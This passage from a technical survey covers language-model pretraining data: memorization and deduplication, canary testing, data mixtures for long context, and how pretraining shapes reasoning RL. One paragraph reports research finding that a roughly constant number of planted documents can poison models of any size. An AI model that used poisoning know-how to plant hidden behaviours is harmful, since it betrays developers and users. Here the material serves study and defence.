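- **Prompt length.** The largest model reproduced 33% of the endings after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

The sample deliberately over-represented repeated passages, so the percentages are much higher than they would be for the corpus as a whole. In a random sample of 1,000-token sequences, the largest model reproduced 7% of the endings and the smallest 4%. Lucky guesses explain only a little of the main result, since a GPT-2 model trained on other data completed about 6% of the sample weighted toward repeated passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

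The effect of copies is less regular in T5 models, which learn by filling in gaps in text. They memorized passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196, because many passages in the first group were mostly blank space.

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, found a different curve when they fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models on a million short sequences. Between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, the memorized share m followed

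m ∝ N^b,

where b was 0.39 for chatbot conversations, 0.43 for code and 0.83 for web text. A tenfold increase in model size therefore multiplied memorization by 2.5, 2.7 and 6.8. With only five sizes, the exponents are uncertain. The 95% interval for code runs from 0.15 to 0.72, which means anything from a 1.4-fold to a 5.2-fold increase.

Memorization grows with model size partly because larger models have more capacity. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that the number of bits a model can memorize rises roughly in proportion to its parameter count, even for sequences with no structure to learn. *Democratizing AI* (2025) found memorization hard to observe in small models, while a 70-billion-parameter model memorized whole documents after training on them once.

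### Which passages will the larger model memorize?

A developer may care less about how much a model memorizes in total than about whether it memorizes particular passages, such as medical records. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested whether small models can predict which passages a larger model will memorize. They used Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text in the same order. The researchers gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly.

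Each small model's memorized passages then served as a prediction of what the 12-billion-parameter model would memorize. Precision is the share of predicted passages that the large model memorized. Recall is the share of the large model's memorized passages that the small model also memorized.

| Small model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% |
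| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 90.9% | 65.8% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% |

If a small model has memorized a passage, the large one almost certainly will too. But a small model's failure to memorize a passage is only weak evidence that the large one won't. The large model memorized 1.62% of about 146 million sequences, or roughly 2.4 million, and the 70-million-parameter model had not memorized about 1.9 million of those. Missing a passage is worse than a false alarm, which wastes only a little testing, because the finished model can then reveal private data.

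The pattern was almost the same for models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. Stopping the large model early didn't help much either. After 23 million sequences, the 12-billion-parameter model's recall was 50%, measured on the text it had read by then. It had used as much compute as a full run of a 1.9-billion-parameter model, and the finished 1.4-billion-parameter model did slightly better with less compute. Biderman and colleagues advise against using much smaller models to predict memorization.

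Borkar and colleagues found the same asymmetry in fine-tuning. The 14-billion-parameter model memorized 93% to 95% of what the 0.5-billion-parameter model had memorized, plus much more. They got better predictions by training a classifier on the small model's results. The classifier learned which features of a sequence correlate with memorization, including its loss before fine-tuning and how far that loss falls after one training step on the sequence. They then computed the same features with the larger base model.

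Given one sequence that the 14-billion-parameter model memorized and one that it didn't, the classifier ranked the memorized one higher 96.5% of the time for web text, 90.9% for code and 73.4% for chatbot conversations. The classifier is useful for screening fine-tuning data but can't screen a pretraining corpus, because its features come from a large base model that doesn't exist until pretraining is over.

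Borkar and colleagues also compared memorized sequences with others that were equally easy for a base model to learn. In one such group of mathematical web pages, the eight-token phrases in a typical memorized sequence occurred 4,700 times elsewhere in the fine-tuning data, compared with 35 times for a sequence the model didn't memorize. Repetition is therefore a large part of what a small test needs to reproduce.

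### Planting passages in the training data

In an ordinary corpus, it is hard to tell whether a model memorized a passage because it appeared many times or because it was easy to predict. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by planting passages in the training data and randomly assigning most of them to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The passages included book extracts, invented biographies and benchmark questions. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, with and without the planted passages.

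One of their tests takes a planted item and a similar item left out of training, and checks which has the lower loss. A model that had learned nothing about the planted items would give them the lower loss 50% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens gave these results:

| Copies | Extracts from little-known books | Biographies | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
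| 4 | 55.6% | 65.2% | 62.8% |
| 16 | 73.2% | 89.7% | 85.7% |
| 64 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |

The 8-billion-parameter model showed memorization at fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter one, as the earlier work would suggest. But the number of copies wasn't enough to predict the result, because at the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than models trained on 100 billion. In the longer run, each passage is a smaller share of the text, and the model has more time to forget it between repetitions.

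Memorization also depended on when the passages appeared in training. The finished 1-billion-parameter model hadn't retained passages that appeared only in the first quarter, and it memorized more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. This complicates Biderman and colleagues' proposal to put sensitive text early so that developers can check for memorization and stop the run if necessary, because such a check could find memorization that would have faded by the end.

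Even a single copy of a question raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA in the models trained on 100 billion tokens. The models mostly did no better on other questions from the same benchmarks, so the gain came from remembering answers. A random 1% sample of the corpus would usually leave out that copy, and an ablation on the sample would then not detect the effect.

### Why a small sample can't test deduplication

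Suppose a document has n copies in a corpus, and an ablation trains on a random fraction f of the documents. The chance that exactly j copies end up in the sample is

P(j) = [n!/(j!(n − j)!)] · f^j · (1 − f)^(n−j).

A document with 100 copies in the corpus would appear on average once in a 1% sample (100 × 0.01 = 1). The chance that it doesn't appear is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that it appears exactly once is also about 37%, and the chance that it appears two or more times is about 26%. The full run would train on the document 100 times, but most small runs would train on it at most once. Deduplicating the corpus before sampling would therefore change very little of the proxy model's training data.

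Penedo and colleagues recognised this problem when they built FineWeb. They simulated a 20-trillion-token corpus made of 100 identical snapshots, so that every document had 100 copies, and concluded that small ablations are "ineffective for deduplication analysis". The formula gives these figures for their example:

| Tokens in the sample | Expected copies of each document | Sampled documents with another copy in the sample |
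|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 28 billion (a FineWeb filter test) | 0.14 | 13% |
| 100 billion | 0.5 | 39% |
| 350 billion (a FineWeb deduplication test) | 1.75 | 83% |
| 1 trillion | 5 | 99% |

This was a deliberately extreme case, and Penedo and colleagues used the longer 350-billion-token runs for their deduplication decisions. Even those runs were too short to reproduce the repetition in a full pass. If a page appeared in all 96 real snapshots, a 350-billion-token sample would contain fewer than two copies on average. The finding that deduplicating each snapshot separately works better is therefore good evidence about which pages to favour, but weak evidence about the effect of training on one page 96 times.

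A later test had a similar limitation. On a discussion page for FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face reports that removing duplicates across snapshots leaves about 200 billion unique tokens. Doing so neither helped nor harmed a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion tokens. A run of that length goes through the deduplicated version about 1.75 times. The same run on the original 1.3 trillion tokens also includes about 1.75 copies of each document on average, though the number varies more between documents. Both versions involved only mild repetition, so it isn't surprising that the results didn't differ.

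Small runs can detect very large groups of duplicates. Salesforce found one document 17,049 times in the released FineWeb, and a 28-billion-token sample would contain about 32 copies of it. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups with hundreds of thousands of copies. *GneissWeb* (2025) did measure a consistent benefit from removing repeated passages within and across documents, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion tokens. FineWeb's method instead detects documents that are similar overall.

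Deduplication reduces memorization, but imperfectly. Carlini and colleagues tested models from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, removing exact repeats cut the memorized share from 3.6% to 1.2%. It didn't help with passages that had more than about 100 copies, perhaps because some near-copies survived. Removing all repetition also has a drawback. *FineWeb2* (2025) found that even languages that gained little from deduplication benefited when documents with more original copies were then repeated more often.

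### The most harmful number of copies depends on model size

Even a small run with the right number of copies could give a misleading estimate of the damage. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) found that repeating even a small part of the training data can shift a model from learning general patterns to memorizing. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how this changes with size in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*. In every run, 90% of the tokens were new and 10% came from a repeated pool. They varied the number of copies but kept the total fixed, so more copies meant a smaller pool.

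The loss on new text was worst at an intermediate number of copies. One explanation is that a tiny pool takes little capacity to memorize, while text with only a few copies is hard to memorize at all. In between, a model can spend much of its capacity on the pool. The worst number was about 1,400 copies for a 34-million-parameter model and 155 for a 344-million-parameter one. It fell almost in inverse proportion to model size:

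R_peak = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ · N^(−0.96).

For a 1-billion-parameter model, the formula gives about 53 copies. The largest model in the experiment was small, and the formula must fail at some larger size because it eventually predicts fewer than one copy. Within the tested range, the maximum damage from repetition also grew with model size, from the equivalent of 19% of the compute wasted in the smallest model to 33% in the largest. A developer who tested only the smallest model could conclude that 155 copies were fairly safe, although that number was close to the most damaging for a model ten times as large.

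### Number of documents or share of the corpus?

Random sampling preserves a document type's share of the corpus but reduces the number of such documents. A sample can therefore preserve an effect that depends on share, as with the threshold for recalling invented biographies, but remove one that depends on number. Suppose a model needs 500 examples to learn some behaviour and the full corpus has 2,000. A 1% sample would have about 20, so a model trained on it would not learn the behaviour.

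The clearest evidence for such an effect comes from data poisoning, in which someone plants documents to teach a model an unwanted behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that it took about the same number of planted documents to poison models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the planted documents were a far smaller share of their data.

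Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. That can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also halved and doubled the amount of ordinary text for their two smaller model sizes and got similar results. Ordinary text may also do little to undo what a model learns from the planted documents, because it has little bearing on an unusual behaviour. Further training on clean text weakened the effect, but slowly.

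The Hubble results seem to conflict with this, since more ordinary text did reduce memorization there, but the two experiments measured different things. All the planted documents in the poisoning experiment taught one simple behaviour, and the models learned it so thoroughly that a moderate weakening might not have shown. In Hubble, Wei and colleagues measured recall of thousands of separate passages, many of them only partly learned. A developer can't assume that the number of planted documents is always what matters, or that their share of the training data always is.

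### Testing for memorization in advance

The most direct test of memorization is to plant marked passages, often called canaries, in the training data. Developers choose texts that appear nowhere else in the corpus, assign them different numbers of copies at random, and hold some back for comparison. The comparison group is essential because a model can sometimes reproduce a passage that was left out of its training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) removed 1,000 sequences from a 1-billion-parameter model's training data, and the model could still reproduce a significant number of them. Hubble's planted passages made up only 0.08% of the 100-billion-token corpus and didn't harm general performance.

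A short run can't match both the number of copies of a planted text and their frequency in the full run. If the short run is a hundredth as long, planting the same number of copies makes them a hundred times as frequent, and keeping the frequency the same reduces 100 copies to one. A test therefore needs several copy counts and at least two run lengths.

Canaries can also mislead if they don't resemble the text they stand in for. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned models on records containing known secrets. When the prompt already contained the secret, a model could learn to copy it from the prompt and still fail to recall it later, even after many repetitions. Recall could become reliable when training required the model to predict the secret from its surroundings. The results also depended on when a canary appeared and on the other canaries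 in the data.

For duplicates already in a corpus, developers can sample whole groups of copies, as Fang and colleagues did with DCLM-Baseline. This preserves the copy counts but puts the copies closer together than in the full run, so it may exaggerate memorization.

Testing models of several sizes would show how quickly memorization grows with size, but not which passages a larger model will memorize. Small models also need a more sensitive measure than exact reproduction. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compared two training methods and found exact reproduction too rare at 1 billion parameters for a stable comparison. It instead used ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of a text reappears in the same order, and found the same trends as at 3 billion. In Hubble, loss also revealed memorization of some Wikipedia passages after 4 copies, while exact reproduction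 did not detect any until 16.

Developers can use such tests both to measure the risk and to choose a remedy. Goldfish Loss, for example, leaves some tokens out of the loss calculation, so the model is not trained to predict them, which makes passages harder to reproduce word for word. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested it on planted book extracts. After 128 exposures, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on ROUGE-L for most extracts, while models trained with Goldfish Loss stayed below 0.4. *Apertus* (2025) reports using Goldfish Loss in full-scale training runs, also with planted book extracts. Its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models both scored about 0.18, no higher than for unrelated books, however many times the extracts appeared in training.

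## Which texts build long-context ability?

Cutting a corpus into short training sequences loses the connections between distant parts of a document. A model's context length is the number of tokens it can take in at once, which was 2,048 for the FineWeb proxies. If a character's name recurs in a novel 40,000 tokens after the character first appears, a model with that context length has to predict the name without seeing the earlier passage. It learns about as much from twenty unrelated passages as from twenty consecutive ones, so the long-range connections in books give a corpus almost no advantage in these ablations.

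The usual benchmarks can't reveal the difference either, because their questions are short. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that scores tended to level off or fall once the training sequences were 15 to 32 times as long as the average test item. By that rough rule, scores on a benchmark with 60-token questions would stop improving once training sequences reached about 900 to 1,900 tokens.

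Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Long Documents Matter?*, measured how much a short test can miss. They continued training Qwen3-8B on 20 billion tokens, in sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. One of the three training mixtures contained only short documents, packed together to fill each sequence. In the other two, long documents made up 34% of the tokens. They tested long-context ability with RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding planted facts and counting words.

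| Long documents in the mixture | Seven short benchmarks | RULER, average of all lengths | RULER at 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.42 | 83.72 | 67.39 |
| Chosen at random | 63.42 | 85.61 | 73.12 |
| Chosen for long-range connections | 63.46 | 87.08 | 77.20 |

The short benchmarks included HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and ARC, four of the eight that FineWeb's developers used. The three mixtures are indistinguishable on these tests but differ by up to ten points at full length.

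### Where long documents come from

Ordinary web corpora contain very few long documents. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, found that only 0.3% of documents in a FineWeb snapshot had more than 8,000 tokens, compared with 0.8% in FineWeb-Edu, 1.7% in DCLM-Baseline and 64% among arXiv papers. Quality filters therefore don't necessarily remove long text, but length rules like those Ettinger and colleagues applied to web pages can.

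In SlimPajama, an open corpus of 627 billion tokens, documents of at least 64,000 tokens contain 33.2 billion tokens in the books subset, 15.3 billion in Common Crawl and less than 0.1 billion in C4. A 20-billion-token training stage with 60% long text needs 12 billion tokens from long documents, so a developer who took them all from C4 would have to repeat those documents more than 120 times.

Developers can also create long documents by joining short ones that belong together. In SlimPajama, long individual code files contain only 2.8 billion tokens. When Gao and colleagues joined all the files of each project in another code collection, they got 98.8 billion tokens of long documents. Ettinger and colleagues instead collected 639 billion tokens of scientific PDFs, including about 240 billion in PDFs longer than 64,000 tokens.

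Packing, the step that fits documents into sequences of equal length, can split a long document and break the connections between its parts. Suppose the sequences hold 8,000 tokens and the documents have 5,000, 6,000, 3,000 and 2,000. The standard method joins the documents in that order and cuts every 8,000 tokens, which splits the second document in half. Best-fit packing puts the first with the third and the second with the fourth, so all four stay whole. Ettinger and colleagues got substantially better long-context scores with best-fit packing.

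Long sequences don't guarantee much practice with long contexts. If a document starts at position s in a sequence, the token at position i has only

ℓ = i − s

earlier tokens of its own document to draw on. In sequences of 16,000 tokens, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?*, found that 72.6% of the loss came from tokens with ℓ below 4,000. They then gave tokens with a larger ℓ more weight in the loss and left the text unchanged. This raised the long-context share of the loss only from 27.4% to 30.3%, but scores improved in all 28 comparisons across seven models. The gains ranged from 0.8 points for a 1-billion-parameter model to 17.9 points for a 3-billion-parameter one. A comparison of corpora therefore has to hold packing and weighting fixed, or it may credit the text with their effects.

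### Extending the context

Training on long sequences takes a lot of compute because a standard model compares every token with all earlier ones. Developers therefore usually pretrain on sequences of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and extend the context in a later stage. They first adjust how the model represents positions. Most models use RoPE, which encodes each token's position as a set of rotations, and slowing the rotations helps the model handle greater distances. Developers then continue training on a mixture of long and short documents.

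Adjusting the rotation setting can matter more than the choice of text. Using the same data, Gao and colleagues got an average long-context score of 29.1 with the original setting and 54.6 with a better one.

Early results suggested that extending a model's context took little compute. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model on short sequences and lengthening them later took about 40% less compute than using 32,000-token sequences throughout, with almost no loss of performance. In *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context*, Fu, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed that models acquire most of their long-context ability during ordinary pretraining. In their experiments, training on another 500 million to 5 billion tokens was enough for a model to retrieve information from anywhere in a 128,000-token context.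 They also found that increasing the share of long documents while keeping a balance of subjects worked better than simply adding more books.

Gao and colleagues tested the choice of text more widely while developing ProLong, an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained Llama-3-8B on 5 billion tokens of each mixture. Every mixture was 60% long text, and the short text was the same in all of them. They then fine-tuned each model and tested it on six kinds of task from the HELMET collection, at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The table gives scores for three of the six, along with the overall average. Recall means looking up a value in a long list, and re-ranking means sorting many documents by relevance to a query.

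| Long text | Recall | Re-ranking | Learning from examples in the prompt | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 84.1 | 28.1 | 67.5 | 50.9 |
| Books | 94.9 | 30.7 | 72.2 | 53.8 |
| Code projects | 99.2 | 29.0 | 61.2 | 52.3 |
| Books and code, half each | 96.0 | 29.4 | 73.9 | 54.6 |

A developer who tested only recall would train on code alone and get a model that scores almost 13 points lower on learning from examples than the one trained on the half-and-half mixture.

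The choice of short text mattered too. Using DCLM-Baseline for the other 40% gave a long-context average of 52.0, compared with 54.6 for a blend of web pages, Wikipedia, mathematics and other sources. Training on long text alone lowered even the long-context average, which was highest with 60% long text.

Training on sequences longer than the test length also helped. Gao and colleagues took a model already extended to 64,000 tokens and trained it for another 4 billion tokens, either at that length or at 512,000. Tested at 64,000 tokens, the model trained at 512,000 scored 98.5 on recall and 32.9 on re-ranking, compared with 95.0 and 28.0 for the other. They explain that longer documents contain more long-range connections to learn from. If a skill requires practice on connections that span exactly d tokens, a document of length nd contains nd − d + 1 such spans, while n separate documents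 of length d contain only n. With d = 64,000 and n = 8, that is 448,001 spans compared with 8. Real skills surely carry over between distances, so the true advantage is much smaller. Training at the longer length also takes more compute: 20 billion tokens took 12,200 GPU hours, compared with 2,200 at the shorter length.

Later recipes use different mixtures. Ettinger and colleagues used 34% long text, which lowered scores on ordinary tasks by 0.8 points, because 66% lowered them by 2.5. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) gives 25% to 30% as common practice. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a search over mixtures in which RULER gains often came with losses elsewhere. Its developers settled on 50% natural long text, 15% synthetic data and 35% text from earlier stages. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes three stages with context lengths of 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 tokens, and the last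 stage still includes shorter text. The best share probably depends on the model and on how much ordinary ability its developers will give up. A mixture that helps one model may also not help another. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that its developers tried Olmo 3's long-context mixture and could not reproduce its gains.

### Do tests of the base model reveal the gains?

Gao and colleagues continued training Llama-3-8B on the data mixture from Fu and colleagues and tested the model at several points, both before and after SFT on short conversations. After SFT, scores for re-ranking and for answering questions from retrieved documents kept rising with more long-context training, while the improvement without SFT was less clear or absent. SFT did not add much variation between two repeated runs, so the clearer trend is unlikely to be noise.

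Testing only the base model could also have led to the wrong mixture. Before SFT, performance on recall and question answering from retrieved documents was better with a high share of long text. After SFT, performance on the same tasks got much worse as that share rose. Gao and colleagues suspect that a model specialised in long text is a poor starting point for general fine-tuning. The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, and a different fine-tuning set might change the best share.

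Rankings from base-model tests sometimes hold after fine-tuning. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the three Qwen3-8B models in the first table, and the models ranked in the same order on two further long-context tests. But the differences were small. On one test of 503 questions, the model trained on selected documents beat the one trained on random long documents by 1.1 points, or about six questions.

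### Finding a sentence or understanding a book

In the best-known long-context test, needle-in-a-haystack, the model must repeat a sentence hidden in a long text. Models can pass it without being able to combine information from different parts of the text. When Gao and colleagues applied the mixture from Fu and colleagues to Llama-3-8B, the model scored 100% on the needle test, the same as Llama 3.1 70B. On re-ranking, it scored 23.1, compared with 49.2 for the larger model.

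The needle test is therefore a poor way to compare corpora. Even on HELMET's harder recall task, that mixture and ProLong's scored about the same, at 95.8 and 96.0. They differed by 6.3 points on re-ranking and by 4.7 on questions about whole books.

Recall scores are still informative when the task is hard for the model. Jia and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 6 billion tokens of long documents chosen in different ways. Their best method compares how well a scoring model predicts each token with a short context and with a long one. A token counts as "key" if the long context makes it much more predictable, as it might for the name in the novel, and they kept documents in which more than 5% of the scored tokens were key. Training on these documents instead of random long ones raised recall at 128,000 tokens from 62.8 to 83.5. Scores on questions about long documents changed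 by at most 1.1 points at any length, and RULER's counting and variable-tracking tasks showed no consistent gain.

General quality filters did no better than random selection in the same study. Ettinger and colleagues had found no benefit from selecting documents by key tokens, but they removed either only the lowest fifth of documents or both extremes. When Jia and colleagues also removed both extremes, the benefit they had found nearly disappeared, so the documents with the most key tokens may be the valuable ones.

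Long documents may contain too few examples of combining evidence. To add some, Ettinger and colleagues inserted questions into their PDFs, such as how often a word occurs in a section. This raised RULER scores, but RULER also includes counting tasks, so part of the gain may come from practice. RULER can also exaggerate differences between models. At 65,000 tokens, Mistral Small 3.1 beat Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model by 9.1 points on RULER but only 0.2 on HELMET, which Ettinger and colleagues had not used to make development decisions for Olmo 3.

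NoCha is a harder test of reading. It presents two contradictory claims about a recent novel, and the model must judge both correctly, so random guessing scores 25%. ProLong scored 98.8 on recall at 128,000 tokens, but on NoCha it scored 28.4% for books under 75,000 tokens and below chance for longer ones. NoCha would have been too hard to reveal differences between training corpora in models like this one. Re-ranking and questions about books are more useful at that level, though stronger models need harder tests.

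Perplexity on long text is another candidate, but the evidence seems contradictory. Gao and colleagues found that perplexity on books kept improving as the share of long text rose to 100%, even though performance on long-context tasks fell. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that perplexity tracked later performance better than needle scores did. But that comparison used perplexity on the answers to needle questions and covered only one model trained on one mixture. Perplexity can show whether a run is still improving without showing which of two corpora is better.

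### Can a late stage repair earlier choices?

If a short extension stage can supply long-context ability, the original pretraining corpus may matter little. The early results support this view, as does a Microsoft finding that Jia and colleagues cite. For its MAI-Thinking-1 model, Microsoft found that repacking its existing mid-training mixture into sequences of 256,000 tokens was sufficient. In Jia and colleagues' own comparison, however, natural long documents beat a repacked mixture by 2.5 to 3.3 points at 128,000 tokens.

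The stage may also need to be long, though the number of tokens needed can differ greatly between models. Liang and colleagues used 200 billion tokens to extend the context of Hunyuan-A13B, a model with 80 billion parameters, 13 billion of them used per token. Needle-in-a-haystack scores were nearly perfect after 20 billion tokens, but perplexity on the answers improved until about 150 billion. Scores after brief fine-tuning rose from 68.7 to 79.4 on RULER's question-answering tasks over the first 100 billion tokens. By contrast, *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes essentially no gain beyond 30 billion.

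The strongest evidence that early choices have lasting effects comes from a study of architecture. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) pretrained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data and extended their context windows in the same way. The models' HELMET scores at 32,000 tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, and average performance on 16 ordinary benchmarks before extension explained only 17% of that variation. The worst architecture scored lower after 50 billion tokens of extension than Llama 3's architecture did after 1 billion. But pretraining on sequences of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192 lowered scores by only 1 to 2 points on average, so the effect of short pretraining sequences may be easier to repair than that of a poor architecture.

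There is less evidence on data used before context extension. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compares a model that went straight to context extension with one that was first mid-trained on 100 billion tokens at a context length of 256,000. After extension, the second model did better at every length from 64,000 to 256,000 tokens. It had also trained on more text, which may explain part of the gain.

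A direct test would be to pretrain identical models on corpora with different amounts of long text, then extend them all on the same mixture. This might not require full pretraining runs, because when Bertsch and colleagues extended two designs after 70 billion, 140 billion, 280 billion and 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, the same design was ahead each time.

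## How does pretraining data limit what reasoning training can achieve?

Context extension can fill some gaps left by pretraining because it gives the model new text. Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies problems but no solutions, so it can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally.

In GRPO, a common form of RL for reasoning, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. A program gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

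A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem on 5% of tries has a 34% chance of at least one correct answer in eight, while a model that solves it on 0.1% of tries has a 0.8% chance.

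Pass@1 is a model's ordinary accuracy, and pass@k is the share of problems it solves at least once in k tries. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each try has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it within k tries. A base model with a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test would therefore have a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@128 of 99.9%. If RL then trained it to solve 60% of the problems every time and the rest never, both scores would become 60%, and the model would be far more useful even though it could solve fewer of the problems.

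### Does RL teach anything new?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) found this pattern in real models by comparing Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained by RL. The RL versions had better pass@1 on every mathematics benchmark, but the base models overtook them on pass@k as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 points at k = 128.

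With that many tries, a model could reach some correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems the models solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly only after RL. Before RL, the model could solve all 29 when given up to 64 tries.

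RL can sometimes train a model to solve problems that it had failed to solve before. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model fully solved none of a family of puzzles in 128 tries, and RL in several stages brought it to 100%. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) tested models on mathematics problems that their base versions had failed to solve, and RL achieved only modest gains even with 1,024 tries per problem. The paper attributes this to RL failing to find the right reasoning, not to the reasoning being impossible to learn.

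### An experiment with arithmetic problems

These studies used models with largely unknown pretraining data, so they can't show which skills the models had already learned from it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by generating all the data themselves. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems.

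The generator first builds a graph of which quantities depend on which others, then fills in numbers and turns the graph into a story. For example, a city might have 3 high schools, the same number of elementary schools and 2 medical schools, and the question might be how many schools it has altogether. The same graph could also become a problem about animals in zoos or films at festivals. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty.

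A program then checks the model's reasoning as well as its answer. It converts the written solution back into a graph and compares it with the original. Every quantity must have the right value and be calculated from the right earlier quantities. A model that reached 8 schools by adding the wrong numbers would fail.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied RL using problems from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems within the pretraining range, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. On problems harder than those in pretraining, RL improved pass@128 by up to 42 points when the RL problems had 11 to 14 operations. The paper describes problems of that difficulty as being at the base model's "edge of competence", because the model solved them only some of the time. When the RL problems had 17 to 20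 operations, the reward hardly rose.

This result explains much of the earlier disagreement. Yue and colleagues used standard math and programming tests, which pretraining data cover well, while most of the evidence for new abilities comes from unusual puzzles.

### How much exposure does RL need?

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of school problems in the pretraining corpus, using 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. These problems had only two operations each, while the zoo problems that made up nearly all of the corpus had 2 to 20. They then trained the model with RL on equal numbers of zoo and school problems at every difficulty.

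With 0% or 0.1% exposure, the models failed to transfer their skill to school problems. With 1%, or about 100 million tokens, they succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The models had learned long chains of reasoning from the zoo problems but still needed some practice applying arithmetic to schools.

The threshold of between 0.1% and 1% applies only to these very simple examples. When the school problems covered the full range of difficulty, 0.1% was enough, and the skill transferred even when RL used no school problems. When simple examples made up 1% of the pretraining data, RL also needed a fair number of school problems. Raising the share of school problems in the RL data to about 10% improved pass@128 on schools by more than 76 points. A corpus can therefore fail to prepare a model for RL because it has too few examples of a subject or because the examples are too simple.

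An ordinary ablation would probably miss the difference between 0.1% and 1%, because the two corpora are otherwise almost identical and the average score across many subjects would barely change. A test of simple school problems might detect it, but someone would have to know in advance that the subject would matter during RL.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of the hardest pretraining problems, those with 8 to 10 operations, while keeping the RL data fixed. Models pretrained on more of these problems scored better both before and after RL, so in this case the base models' scores did predict the final order. RL improved the model most at a share of 20%, where pass@128 on the hardest test problems rose by more than 22 points. Larger shares gave higher final scores, so a developer who chose a corpus by how much RL improved the model would have picked the wrong one.

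### Adding reasoning data to a trillion-token run

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, studied much larger models trained on natural text. They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. The baseline used a general corpus of web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, question-and-answer text with worked reasoning made up 20% of the mixture:

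- **Diverse set:** 336 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science and general questions, of uneven quality.
- **High-quality set:** 1.2 million problems, mostly in mathematics, with long solutions written by strong models.
- **Both sets:** the diverse set with the high-quality set added.

Akter and colleagues then used the high-quality set for SFT on all four models. They also applied RL to the baseline and to the model trained on both sets.

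The paper's overall averages use different tests at each stage, so they can't show whether a model improved from one stage to the next. The last three columns instead average the four tests that appear at every stage: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics), MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | All base-model tests | All tests after SFT | Four shared tests, base | Four shared tests, after SFT | Four shared tests, after RL |
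|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 | 47.2 | 60.7 | 58.4 |
| High-quality set | 55.0 | 37.3 | 49.7 | 69.3 | – |
| Diverse set | 64.1 | 46.7 | 65.0 | 75.8 | – |
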